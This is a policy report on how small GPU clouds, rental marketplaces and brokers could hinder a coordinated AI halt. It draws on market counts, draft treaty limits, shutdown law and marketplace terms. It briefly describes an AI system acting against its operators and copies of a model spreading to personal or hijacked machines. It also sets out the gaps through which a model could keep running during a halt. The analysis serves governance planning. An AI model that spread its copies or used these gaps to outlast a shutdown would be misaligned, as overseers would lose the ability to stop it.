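# Small GPU clouds, rental marketplaces and peer-to-peer inference networks as obstacles to an AI halt

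## What a halt would have to stop, and who rents out AI hardware

An AI halt is a coordinated stop, voluntary or ordered, to training or running a defined class of AI systems. A few very large cloud companies called hyperscalers, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, operate some of the biggest installations of the specialised hardware these systems run on. Hundreds of smaller firms also rent out AI hardware, individuals list their own machines on rental sites, and volunteers pool computers over the internet. How much these smaller operators would obstruct a halt depends first on what the halt has to stop.

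An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training the model, which means passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting the numbers until its output improves. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. For large models, most training and inference happens on GPUs, processors originally designed for graphics.

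Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, takes far more hardware than running it (inference). In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) puts the hardware for training at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while the trained model can run on a single cluster of a few GPUs. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, whose Technical Governance Team has written several of the more detailed proposals for a halt.

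### Forms of halt, and two aims

Governments could plan a halt well ahead, with a treaty, inspectors and a register of sites, or they might have to improvise one in hours because a system already running has turned out to be dangerous. Companies sometimes stop work voluntarily. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 OpenAI paused the internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened security controls, while development continued. An ordered halt also binds firms that would rather carry on, which matters a good deal when there are hundreds of firms.

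A halt on training would let people keep using existing models, but a halt on inference would take those services away and would have to reach much smaller installations. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) also treat post-training (further tuning of a model after its main training run) as an activity that authorities may need to restrict.

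Any of these can serve two aims, which differ greatly in how far an order must reach. One is to cut the total computing power used for AI. The vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, so an order that reached those sites would achieve most of the cut. A small cloud that ignored it would barely change the total.

The other aim is to stop every copy of a particular model. A single surviving copy defeats this aim, so the share of chips shut down matters very little. If an order shut down 95 per cent of the world's AI chips, it would be a major success by the first measure, but the remaining 5 per cent could still run a great many copies of a model that needs only a few GPUs.

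Preventing large training runs falls somewhere in between. Leftover chips matter for training only if somebody can gather enough of them in one place, or link distant chips well enough to train a model across them, which is called distributed training. Barnett lists progress in distributed training among the developments that could make a halt unenforceable.

### The proposals from MIRI

Barnett and colleagues start with computing hardware because they consider it the main point where authorities can intervene. They list measures a halt might need, such as tracking chips, controlling chip factories, monitoring how data centres use their hardware, limiting the spread of weights and restricting research, and grade how ready each one is. They see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors or to inspecting data centres. They think moving chips into a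 small number of declared data centres would take significant effort. They give their lowest grade, which covers measures that lack working prototypes or a settled definition, to chips that securely report their own location and to any scheme to monitor or restrict consumer computers.

They then compare five plans, two of them their own. In the first, the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments respond to an acute emergency and afterwards build a worldwide monitoring regime. The second is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Of the other three, *A Narrow Path* combines licensing with a treaty, *Keep the Future Human* relies on limits enforced in the hardware, and *Superintelligence Strategy* has states deter one another with threats of sabotage. All five require substantial control over computing hardware, and most depend on measures that are not ready. The moratorium is the easiest for rival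 states to verify, but by itself it does not stop any machine already installed, including those of small providers.

A later draft treaty has firmer numbers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a run consumes:

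| Size of training run | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

They estimate that the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, somewhat above the ceiling. Existing models could continue to run. Coalition members would locate AI chips and bring them into monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and 16 cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

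That limit makes sense for a treaty about training, since sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of what a frontier run needs. It would still catch many small clouds, which would have to move their hardware into monitored sites or break it up. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones because, they argue, the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not only from their share of the total. They also expect that inspectors will have to watch smaller clusters over time, since algorithmic improvements have historically cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, and with the same training time, a capability that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. The draft also restricts research for this reason.

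The scheme is harder to apply to inference. The draft acknowledges that controls on running models would have to be more invasive, and it calls for training to stop before anyone builds a model that is dangerous merely to run. Once such a model exists, Barnett writes, authorities would have to consolidate and monitor even the small clusters capable of running it, which he thinks may prove prohibitively difficult. He therefore advises governments to start now by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steering those buyers towards remote access to large, trackable data centres. This would clearly hurt small clouds, and he does not estimate how many chips small owners could hold before it was too many, saying that nobody knows.

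### Stopping a system in an emergency

Authorities planning a halt can take months to count chips, but in an emergency shutdown they have to work with what they know that day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of how AI-related catastrophes might unfold, gives three conditions for switching a system off to work: people must identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. They can meet all three when the model runs on known infrastructure.

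Barnett and colleagues discuss in an appendix how to shut down an AI system in cases such as the system acting on its own against its operators' wishes, or a malicious user running a large cyberattack with it. The first step is to find the physical machines, for instance through the system's internet addresses. If the system runs only in data centres, shutting it down is "relatively technically straightforward". If copies have spread to personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, it is unclear whether a shutdown is feasible. For that case, they suggest further research into measures such as switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. To avoid reaching that point, they suggest measures such as having cloud providers check who their customers are.

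Small GPU providers keep many of their machines in ordinary data centres, where cutting the power is easy. But whoever enforces the halt must first find out which company, which building and which customer's server holds the model, and that search takes longer the more companies there are.

### Closed and open-weight models

How much of this matters for a model depends on who has its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, with the model running on servers the developer runs or has authorised. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model without asking the developer.

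A single order to its developer can therefore halt use of a closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. As Perez describes it, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending with worldwide access on 1 July. Once a developer stops supplying a closed model, intermediaries can no longer provide access to it.

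This holds only while the weights stay where they are. Barnett points out that ordinary training creates many copies of a model across many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, and that an insider at the developer could extract them more easily than an outside thief. Nobody has a method for proving that every copy is gone. An order to the developer can therefore end the official service but gives much weaker assurance that no copy survives elsewhere. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, the developer's cooperation hardly helps, and a halt has to work through the owners of hardware.

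### Who may order a stop

Existing AI law applies mostly to developers and users of AI systems, and hardly at all to the companies that host them. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international codes, technical standards and company frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, but only three, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, provide a way to stop an AI system in operation. The other four apply to a service or its use. For example, a Chinese regulator can order a provider to suspend a service.

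The EU's AI Act requires that human overseers of a high-risk system be able to interrupt it, and organisations using such a system must suspend its use when they have reason to consider that it presents a risk. Public authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission can also require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Refusal can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that a power spread across a whole government, with no institution behind it, would work in a real emergency. Vietnamese agencies may require a temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident.

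The United States has no AI-specific power of this kind. The June order to Anthropic was an export-control measure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large developers to stop inference, cut off access or shut a system down. California's S.B. 1047 would have extended shutdown duties to some operators of computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

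Perez distinguishes six places where someone could interrupt an AI system that acts through software tools: the model itself, its connections to those tools, the server running the surrounding program, the servers running the model, the processors, and the power supply. No instrument in his survey covers the servers, the processors, the power supply, or the sites that distribute model files. He proposes giving an agency emergency power to order compute providers and model-hosting services to interrupt specified activity. Each order would lapse after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need for it.

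His count covers only law written for AI, and general law can also reach hosts. Courts already use it to authorise the takedown of malicious network infrastructure, though mostly after harm has occurred and case by case. Perez uses the Conficker computer worm of 2008 to show a weakness of purely voluntary coordination. Antivirus firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain the worm, but a participant later said that the group could not force members to do anything, because they would quit.

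### From the chip maker to the user

The hosts belong to a long chain of companies that begins with a chip maker such as Nvidia, which designs GPUs and sells them directly or through server manufacturers. The buyer often needs outside money. This may be a loan secured by the GPUs and the contracts to rent them out, or a leasing company may own the equipment and charge for its use.

The machines then need a building with a great deal of power and cooling. Some GPU clouds run their own data centres, and others rent space in another company's, which is called colocation. Computer Weekly's *Do neoclouds mean a world where anything is possible?* describes both arrangements among the neoclouds, newer companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Many of them grew out of cryptocurrency mining, and GPU suppliers have partly financed their growth. The hyperscalers are still far larger, and four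 of them hold almost two-thirds of the whole cloud market. They are also major customers of the neoclouds, so a GPU may sit in one company's building, belong to a second and serve the clients of a third.

Neoclouds also build fast. One colocation executive told Computer Weekly that hyperscalers take years to decide on new GPU clusters, while a neocloud is ready to move in six months or less. An industry association's secretary general expects many neoclouds to fail eventually, but says other companies would buy their assets and keep using them. If he is right, these failures would change which owners a halt has to reach without removing much of the hardware.

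Small providers make up the tier below the largest neoclouds. Some rent out their own servers under their own name. Others, called hosts, list machines on a GPU marketplace, where customers rent them, usually by the hour. A broker may instead match a customer with spare capacity by private arrangement.

The customer is often another business. A model service rents GPUs, loads a model's weights onto them and sells the output, typically charging by the amount of text processed. A router takes requests from many users and forwards each to one of several model services. Like routers, resellers may sell access to a model they do not run. The end user may know only the model's name.

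The companies along this chain know different things about how the hardware is used. The chip maker knows its first buyer, and the landlord knows its tenant and how much power the tenant draws. A GPU cloud knows whose account is paying but may not know which model a customer has loaded. The model service knows which model is running but may own no hardware. Enforcing an order against a particular model therefore requires identifying the companies whose machines the service rents, and the service can change those companies whenever it likes.

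## How many companies hold the capacity

No public register lists the companies that rent out GPUs. The fullest count comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests GPU clouds and ranks them for customers. It was tracking 124 providers in October 2024 and 169 in March 2025. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) put the number at 209 by November 2025. The count rose 69 per cent in thirteen months, although some of the rise may come from SemiAnalysis finding companies that already existed.

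SemiAnalysis has been slow to produce a newer total. In *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, published in April, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) added eleven companies, including some from Slovakia, Vietnam, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but did not recount the market. They planned to test providers for a third edition that summer. In June, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* page still listed that edition as coming soon.

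The 209 companies include neoclouds, hyperscalers, marketplaces and state-backed projects. When SemiAnalysis published its first ranking, Blocks & Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* counted 131 companies, well short of SemiAnalysis's 169, and noted that the market map also included brokers, aggregators and makers of management software. The gap may depend on which of these are counted. Some entries own no machines, and Nanos and colleagues found others that had not yet launched the service they were advertising. A marketplace is one entry but has many separate hosts. So 209 is best read as the number of companies an authority would have to look into, and the number of owners could be lower or much higher.

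### The coverage curve

A count of companies doesn't show how much hardware each one has. SemiAnalysis does not publish a breakdown by company, but two of its reports give a rough idea of how the market is divided. In March 2025, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) rated 26 providers in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* and estimated that they made up about 90 per cent of the GPU rental market by volume. In November, Nanos and colleagues rated 84 providers and claimed that they covered 95 per cent. That leaves 5 per cent for the other 125 tracked companies.

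The differences in average size are enormous:

| Group | Companies | Share of rented GPUs | Average share per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated in March 2025 | 26 | 90% | 3.5% |
| Added by November 2025 | 58 | 5% | 0.09% |
| Tracked but not rated | 125 | 5% | 0.04% |

On these figures, the average company in the top group has about 40 times the capacity of one in the middle group and nearly 90 times that of one in the bottom group. Extending an order from 26 companies to 209 would cover only another tenth of the rented capacity.

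The curve needs some caution because both points are one firm's estimates, and the free part of each article does not show how the firm reached them. The March article's headline refers to the "value" of rented GPUs, but its text refers to their volume. These could differ because a new GPU rents for much more than an old one. The two points are also eight months apart in a market that was growing quickly, so the middle row mixes differences in size with changes over time.

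The figures have two other flaws, with opposite effects. SemiAnalysis rated the clouds it could test or collect customer feedback on, which may not be the largest. The 26 largest companies hold at least as much as the 26 it rated, so reaching 90 per cent takes at most 26 companies. But if there are rental companies that SemiAnalysis does not know about, more than 125 share the remainder, and they may hold more than 5 per cent of the market.

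The curve also includes the hyperscalers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle were all among the rated providers, so the 90 per cent figure does not measure what neoclouds alone hold. The figure covers only hardware for rent, so it leaves out companies that buy GPUs solely for their own use.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI hardware, avoids that last problem by estimating who owns all the leading AI chips, whether or not they are rented out. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each type can perform per second. At the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and three quarters of Google's share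 comes from chips it designed.

The total is also an estimate. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported Epoch's figure of 15 million in January 2026. By May, Josh You (2026) put the total at around 20 million in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which Epoch published. If the five companies owned 71 per cent of 15 million, everyone else had about 4.3 million.

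Small clouds hold less than half of those 4.3 million. Epoch's remainder also includes Chinese companies, the developer xAI, CoreWeave (the largest neocloud), businesses that run AI on their own machines, national laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States, which Nvidia calls sovereign AI. Sovereign projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Epoch thinks companies own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds. Epoch has no full breakdown of the remainder, but it believes neoclouds are probably the most important category after the hyperscalers, and says there are at least dozens of them.

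Neoclouds have about 1.5 to 2.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, against 20 to 24 for Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, according to *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*, Dagens PS's Swedish summary of an article in The Economist. The neocloud figure appears to cover the five largest listed neoclouds: CoreWeave, Nebius, IREN, Applied Digital and Core Scientific. Together they would have between a sixteenth and an eighth of the four giants' capacity.

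The lower figure is hard to believe for 2026. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs NBIS vs IREN* reported that CoreWeave alone had about 1.5 gigawatts in operation in August, which would leave nothing for the other four companies. Adding up the five may also count some capacity twice, because Core Scientific leases sites to CoreWeave under a twelve-year deal that *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* (Bajarin, 2026) values at $10.2 billion. The giants use part of their power for ordinary computing, so the comparison probably understates the neoclouds' share of AI hardware.

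Dagens PS adds that the neoclouds double their capacity roughly every year, growing much faster than the giants. Epoch's data nevertheless show the largest companies gaining share. Both can be true, since the listed neoclouds hold only part of the capacity outside the hyperscalers, and the other owners may have fallen behind. A halt could therefore face fast-growing neoclouds even as the hardware as a whole becomes more concentrated.

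The neoclouds vary widely in size. Converge Digest's *Defining the NeoCloud Era* lists rough capacities for 2025, from a claimed 250,000 H100-equivalents at CoreWeave to an estimated 50,000 GPUs at Lambda and 23,000 at IREN. The newsletter Measured AI's *Neoclouds* says six companies take the vast majority of neocloud revenue: Crusoe, Nebius, Nscale, CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack. Neither source is strong evidence alone, but both fit the curve. Those six companies and the five hyperscalers, eleven in all, own or operate most of the world's AI hardware outside China.

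One company can own a chip while another decides what runs on it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, and Microsoft rents some of its capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own customers. If an order required Microsoft to stop but did not cover the neocloud, Microsoft would return the machines and the neocloud could look for another tenant. By You's estimate, the leading laboratories together use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so an order that covered only them would leave most of it running.

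### A worked example

Suppose a coalition of governments wants to stop a given share of all rented GPU capacity and asks the largest companies first. Converting that share into a number of GPUs requires the size of the rental market, and nobody has published a reliable figure. Epoch cannot tell whether the hyperscalers use more of their chips for cloud customers, their own research or their own products. The table simply assumes that half of the 20 million H100-equivalents are for rent. It also assumes that one copy of a large model needs 16 GPUs, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored site under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

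| Share of rented capacity stopped | Companies that must comply | GPUs still running | Copies of a model they could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | At most 26 | 1,000,000 | 62,500 |
| 95% | At most 84 | 500,000 | 31,250 |
| 99% | 184, or over 1,000 | 100,000 | 6,250 |

If only a quarter of the chips were for rent, the last two columns would halve. The number of companies would stay the same, because it depends only on how the capacity is divided.

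The top two rows come directly from SemiAnalysis's claims. There is no such claim for 99 per cent, so the answer depends on what one assumes about the smallest companies. If the 209 tracked companies are the whole market and the last 125 are all the same size, each of those 125 has 0.04 per cent. Another 100 companies would then have to comply to raise the share from 95 to 99 per cent, making 184 in all. Some of the 125 are probably much larger than others, in which case a coalition that began with the largest would need fewer.

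The other possibility is that the market extends well beyond SemiAnalysis's list. Between its two claims, the uncovered share halved from 10 to 5 per cent while the number of companies rose by a factor of 3.2. If every further halving took 3.2 times as many companies, 209 companies would get a coalition to only about 97 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take nearly 1,300. Two points are a very weak basis for a trend, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how little anyone knows about the last few per cent of the market, where small providers matter most.

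None of this is much of an obstacle to a halt meant to cut total computing power. A government could send an order and an inspector to each of the 26 companies, several of which are hyperscalers it would be dealing with anyway. The 100,000 GPUs left after 99 per cent are covered would be enough for a frontier training run if somebody could gather them in one place, but on these assumptions they belong to dozens of companies with an average of 4,000 each.

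The usefulness of the leftover GPUs depends on the work. Nanos and colleagues compared the full cost of clusters at providers of different quality, using assumptions drawn from their tests and customer interviews. In a cluster of 5,184 GPUs, 4,096 of them working on a single training job, failures and slow repairs waste the equivalent of 21 per cent of the cost at a mid-ranked neocloud, against 6 per cent at a better one, because one broken machine can hold up the entire job. In a 512-GPU cluster running models on eight GPUs at a time, a failure affects only the machine that broke, and the extra failures add about 0.5 per cent. They give this as the reason inference companies can make good use of spare capacity at lower-ranked providers around the world.

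These numbers come from a calculator, not measured outages. The mid-ranked group also includes fairly large companies such as Lambda, so the smallest clouds may do worse. Still, the difference between training and inference is very large, since chips scattered among minor providers are a poor substitute for a big training cluster but nearly as good as any others for running a finished model.

### Stopping every copy

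If the aim is to stop every copy of a model, every company must comply, and the last column of the table matters more than the first.

Getting every company to comply would be hard. Suppose each of the 209 tracked companies has a 99 per cent chance of complying fully, and each decides independently. The coalition would get 99 per cent of the capacity on average, but the chance that every company complies would be only 12 per cent (0.99 to the power of 209). If each company's chance were 99.9 per cent, the chance that all of them comply would rise to 81 per cent.

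Real companies would not decide independently whether to join a halt, because a national law could bring in dozens at once and one government's refusal could keep dozens out. The number of countries therefore matters at least as much as the number of companies. This also makes "sovereign" neoclouds somewhat important. Gartner, a market research company, says in IT-Online's *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (2026) that these companies promise customers by contract that their data and operations will stay within national borders, protected from foreign legal claims. Such a contract cannot stop the home government from shutting the company down, but it could make an order from any other government much slower to take effect.

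SemiAnalysis's list also does not cover everyone who could keep a copy of a model. It leaves out the businesses, universities and laboratories that own GPUs but do not rent them out, any of which could run an open-weight model. It counts a marketplace as one company, although each of the marketplace's hosts might keep a copy. Nobody has counted all the owners of 16 or more suitable GPUs, so even full compliance by all 209 companies on the list would not show that a model was gone.

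### Will there be fewer companies?

Many in the industry expect most of these companies to disappear. IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026) reported in October that Gartner predicts over 80 per cent of neoclouds will cease to operate independently by 2030. Gartner argues that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and earn a 12 per cent return, but it expects AI revenue of no more than $3.6 trillion. Unlike most neoclouds, hyperscalers can cover the shortfall with money from their other businesses. Industry executives expect only seven to ten survivors out of hundreds, according to a report in The Information summarised in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Bounce Overnight After Brutal Week*.

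If there are about 200 neoclouds today, as Dagens PS reports, Gartner's forecast would leave 40 at most. That would barely affect a halt on total computing power, since a few dozen companies already hold nearly all of it. Having fewer companies would help far more with stopping every copy. If each company has a 99 per cent chance of complying, as assumed above, the chance that all comply rises from 12 per cent with 209 companies to 67 per cent with 40 and 90 per cent with ten.

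Another Gartner analyst, David Smith, by contrast, told a conference in October 2026 that customers will use more cloud vendors and that there will be "more providers from more areas", according to IT Brew's *Say goodbye to cloud ‘super vendor’ supremacy*. He meant the cloud market in general, so the two forecasts do not strictly contradict each other. Xataka's *Elon Musk está convencido de que muchas 'neoclouds' desaparecerán* contrasts Elon Musk, who thinks many neoclouds will go bankrupt, with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, who thinks demand will keep them in business. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, because Musk's xAI rents out computing capacity in competition with the neoclouds and Nvidia sells them their chips.

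A company can also cease to operate independently without going bankrupt. The data company Credit Benchmark puts the chance that a neocloud defaults within a year at 4.8 per cent, according to Kulp's *What happens if your neocloud fails?*. At that rate, about 18 per cent would default over four years. To reach Gartner's 80 per cent, either defaults would have to become much more common or most of the companies that disappear would have to merge, sell themselves or leave the business. The research company GlobalData also expects that neoclouds without strong financial backing will have to merge or find a buyer, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026).

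When companies merge, their machines normally keep running. Gartner's Mark McDonald told Kulp that a struggling neocloud's assets would not disappear either, and the industry association in Computer Weekly expected much the same. For now, buyers should be easy to find. In early 2025 Patel and colleagues described a buyers' market with falling rental prices, but by April 2026 Nanos and colleagues reported that prices were rising, and in November an executive at an IT supplier told Kulp that capacity was very difficult to find.

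Gartner's forecasts suggest that there will be fewer neoclouds but that those left will have plenty of business. In June it predicted that neoclouds would take 20 per cent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion. Measured AI, by contrast, estimates that neocloud revenue was already running at $48 billion a year in mid-2026 and expects it to reach $300 billion by 2030, so it either defines the category more broadly or expects much faster growth than Gartner does.

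If fewer companies owned the capacity, an authority would have fewer managers to give orders to and fewer sets of customer records to request, but inspectors would have just as many sites to visit. CoreWeave already has about 51 facilities, according to Asianet Newsable, and a company that bought twenty small clouds might have machines in dozens of towns and several countries.

A collapse in demand is the case in which owners might switch off their machines, because a GPU would no longer earn enough to pay for its electricity. Even then, an owner who needed cash would have a reason to sell. If a hyperscaler bought the hardware, a later halt would have to reach one fewer company. If a liquidator sold it cheaply in small lots, the chips would go to many new owners, most of whom would not be on anyone's list of GPU owners.

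## How hourly GPU marketplaces work and what they can switch off

A GPU marketplace at least knows its hosts, because it has to pay them. The host supplies the machine, the electricity and the internet connection. The marketplace finds customers, takes their money and provides the software that runs their jobs. Vast.ai, founded in 2016, is one of the largest and documents the process in detail.

### From listing to the end of a rental

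A new host on Vast.ai opens an account, passes an identity check and accepts a hosting agreement, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The host then installs Linux, Nvidia's drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software. Customers connect directly to the machine, so it needs its own public internet address, as *Verification Stages* explains. A home connection that shares an address with other households does not work.

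The platform then tests the machine automatically. Hosts can check it themselves first, although *How to Self-Test* warns that meeting the minimum standards does not guarantee verification. A new machine starts with a reliability score of 60 per cent and typically reaches 90 per cent within a few days. The tests cover speed, stability and security, not what customers will run. A machine that fails verification can still appear in search results, marked as unverified.

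The host sets a price and an end date, and can let customers rent only some of the GPUs in a machine. Each rental locks in the terms listed when it begins. Suppose a host lists four GPUs until 31 March and a customer rents two of them. If the host relists the other two until 30 June and a second customer rents them, the host must keep the machine online until 30 June.

Customers can start renting within five minutes with as little as $5, according to Vast.ai's *Rent GPUs*. They search by GPU model, memory and price. Almost all get a container, an isolated software environment that shares the machine's operating system, and a few get a virtual machine, which imitates a complete computer. They pay by the second and can end the rental at any time. Vast.ai guarantees a fixed-price rental until its end date, but pauses a cheaper "interruptible" rental whenever another customer bids more.

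### Open listings, vetted clouds and brokers

Vast.ai accepts hosts ranging from a person with one gaming PC to a professional data centre. Runpod's similar programme for individual hosts, the *Community Cloud host program*, no longer accepts new hosts, although existing ones can continue. Runpod's other service, Secure Cloud, operates only in professional data centres, according to its *Get started*.

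Nvidia runs a far more selective marketplace. According to Nvidia's *Reserve large-scale GPU capacity for AI workloads*, only cloud companies that Nvidia has certified can list capacity, and Nvidia verifies customers too. The customer requests a block of GPUs, a cloud company accepts or declines, and the two sign a contract. Everyone involved would therefore already be identified if an authority wanted to intervene.

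Brokers resell other companies' clouds. Shadeform, which owns no GPUs, tells customers which cloud each machine belongs to. In *Shadeform*, a SemiAnalysis review from November 2025, Nanos, Nishball and Patel counted 23 providers on the platform, the most they had seen on any marketplace. Prime Intellect also aggregates other companies' GPUs. SF Compute, a San Francisco company, adds another layer by letting customers resell GPU time they don't need.

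Some of this business never appears on a public marketplace. Much of Shadeform's revenue comes from large clusters it negotiates privately, particularly for clients in Taiwan, Japan and India. Nanos, Nishball and Patel also report in *Prime Intellect* that they knew of customers running clusters of around 1,000 GPUs that the company had arranged outside its public marketplace.

### Counting hosts and GPUs

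The available figures come partly from the companies and partly from SemiAnalysis. Vast.ai's *Press Kit* gave the company's number of hosts in April 2026, and Vast.ai was advertising its GPU total in October. In *Runpod*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel estimated the size of Runpod's fleet in November 2025.

| Platform | Hosts or suppliers | GPUs | Who reports the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Over 350 hosts | Over 20,000 | Vast.ai |
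| Runpod | Unknown | Over 20,000 | Nanos and colleagues |
| Shadeform | 23 clouds | None of its own | Nanos and colleagues |

Vast.ai's hosts average about 57 GPUs each, according to its figures. Its fleet is about 0.1 per cent of the estimated 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide (You), and the true share is probably lower because many of its GPUs are gaming cards. Marketplaces of this size therefore matter mainly to a halt that aims to stop every copy of a model.

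Adding up the figures for different platforms would count some machines more than once. Nebius, for example, rents out its own GPUs, appears on Shadeform, and supplies Prime Intellect, according to Nebius' *Prime Intellect*. Shadeform supplies Brev, a GPU service owned by Nvidia. If Nebius offered the same 1,000 idle GPUs on all four platforms, adding up the listings would give 4,000.

The same overlap exists among companies. When Nanos and colleagues tested Runpod's cluster service, their first cluster belonged to FarmGPU, which has its own entry in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews*. Verda, Digital Ocean and Hydra Host also have their own entries, and all three sell through Shadeform. Voltage Park, another Shadeform supplier, has bought a marketplace of its own, TensorDock, according to Data Center Dynamics' *GPUaaS provider Voltage Park acquires GPU cloud marketplace TensorDock*.

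Even a single marketplace has more listings than machines. Vast.ai can list a machine with two GPUs as three offers, one for each GPU and one for the pair. By the same rule, a machine with eight GPUs can produce 15 offers: eight single GPUs, four pairs, two groups of four and the whole machine. The platform's more than 10,000 listings could therefore represent far fewer machines.

Because some machines are listed on more than one marketplace, a halt would have to stop fewer machines than the listings suggest. But a machine removed from one marketplace may still be available to rent on others.

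### What the platform can stop

The easiest thing a marketplace can do in a halt is remove its listings, which prevents new rentals but doesn't end existing ones. When a listing expires on Vast.ai, jobs already running on the machine remain until the customers end them, according to the documentation for its *list machine* command. A model already running on a Vast.ai machine could therefore keep running even if the platform delisted every machine on the first day of a halt.

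The marketplace would also have to stop every container, which it could do largely with functions its systems already have. Vast.ai's software pauses interruptible rentals, and its "serverless" service automatically starts and destroys rented instances as demand changes. Runpod runs the container software on the customer's behalf.

Stopping only the containers that run a banned model would be much harder. Runpod advertises that it does not actively monitor customers' work on Secure Cloud. A platform may know that a customer launched a model from one of its ready-made templates, but customers can also install models themselves. In an emergency, the platform might have to stop every customer's work to be sure of stopping one model.

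Shutting down the marketplace could be counterproductive. Since customers connect directly to the host's machine, a container might keep running after the marketplace's website and central servers went offline. An authority would do better to have the platform stop the containers before closing.

Freezing payouts often puts only a little pressure on hosts. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) allows the company to deactivate a host's account and seize earlier earnings for serious or persistent breaches. It requires hosts to withdraw at least once a month. Four GPUs rented continuously at $2 an hour each earn $5,760 in 30 days, or $4,320 after a 25 per cent fee. At the H100 prices quoted in the draft treaty, four GPUs cost about $125,000, so the host would lose far less than the hardware is worth. According to Vast.ai's *Marketplace data snapshot*, its hosts can withdraw any amount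 on a rolling basis, which could leave even less to freeze.

Marketplaces can also ban customers. TensorDock, for example, reserves the right to suspend accounts for excessive network use. But a ban is weak if the customer can open another account. Vast.ai advises hosts who want to try their machines as a customer to open a second account with a different email address.

The contracts can also slow down a host who wants to cooperate. Under TensorDock's agreement, a host with active customers must give a month's notice before withdrawing a machine. For each hour of a long unplanned outage, the host pays five times the machine's hourly earnings, so a machine that earns $1 an hour would incur $120 for one day. The agreement ends if the service becomes illegal, so a legal ban would release the host from these terms, but a request to join a voluntary halt would not.

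Under one clause, the host may ask to end the contract if there is documented evidence that a customer has used the machine for illegal activity, but TensorDock then gets 14 days of free access to transfer the customer's data to another supplier. A halt order would have to override that clause to stop the work from restarting elsewhere.

### What remains in the host's hands

A marketplace controls a machine only while its software is installed, and the host can remove that software. Vast.ai provides a script for this. The host can then run a model on the machine or rent it directly to a customer, and the platform can neither see nor stop it. TensorDock's agreement requires hosts to pay a 10 per cent commission on direct deals with its customers, but a host already defying a halt would probably not be deterred by the commission. TensorDock also does not require exclusivity, so the machine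 may already have customers from elsewhere.

Hosts may also be able to keep a copy of a model after the rental ends. Runpod, which competes with Vast.ai and has an interest in making it look insecure, claims that hosts in some of Vast.ai's tiers keep administrative access to the container software on their machines. If the claim is right, such a host might be able to copy the weights a customer had loaded, and stopping the container would not prove that the model was gone from the machine.

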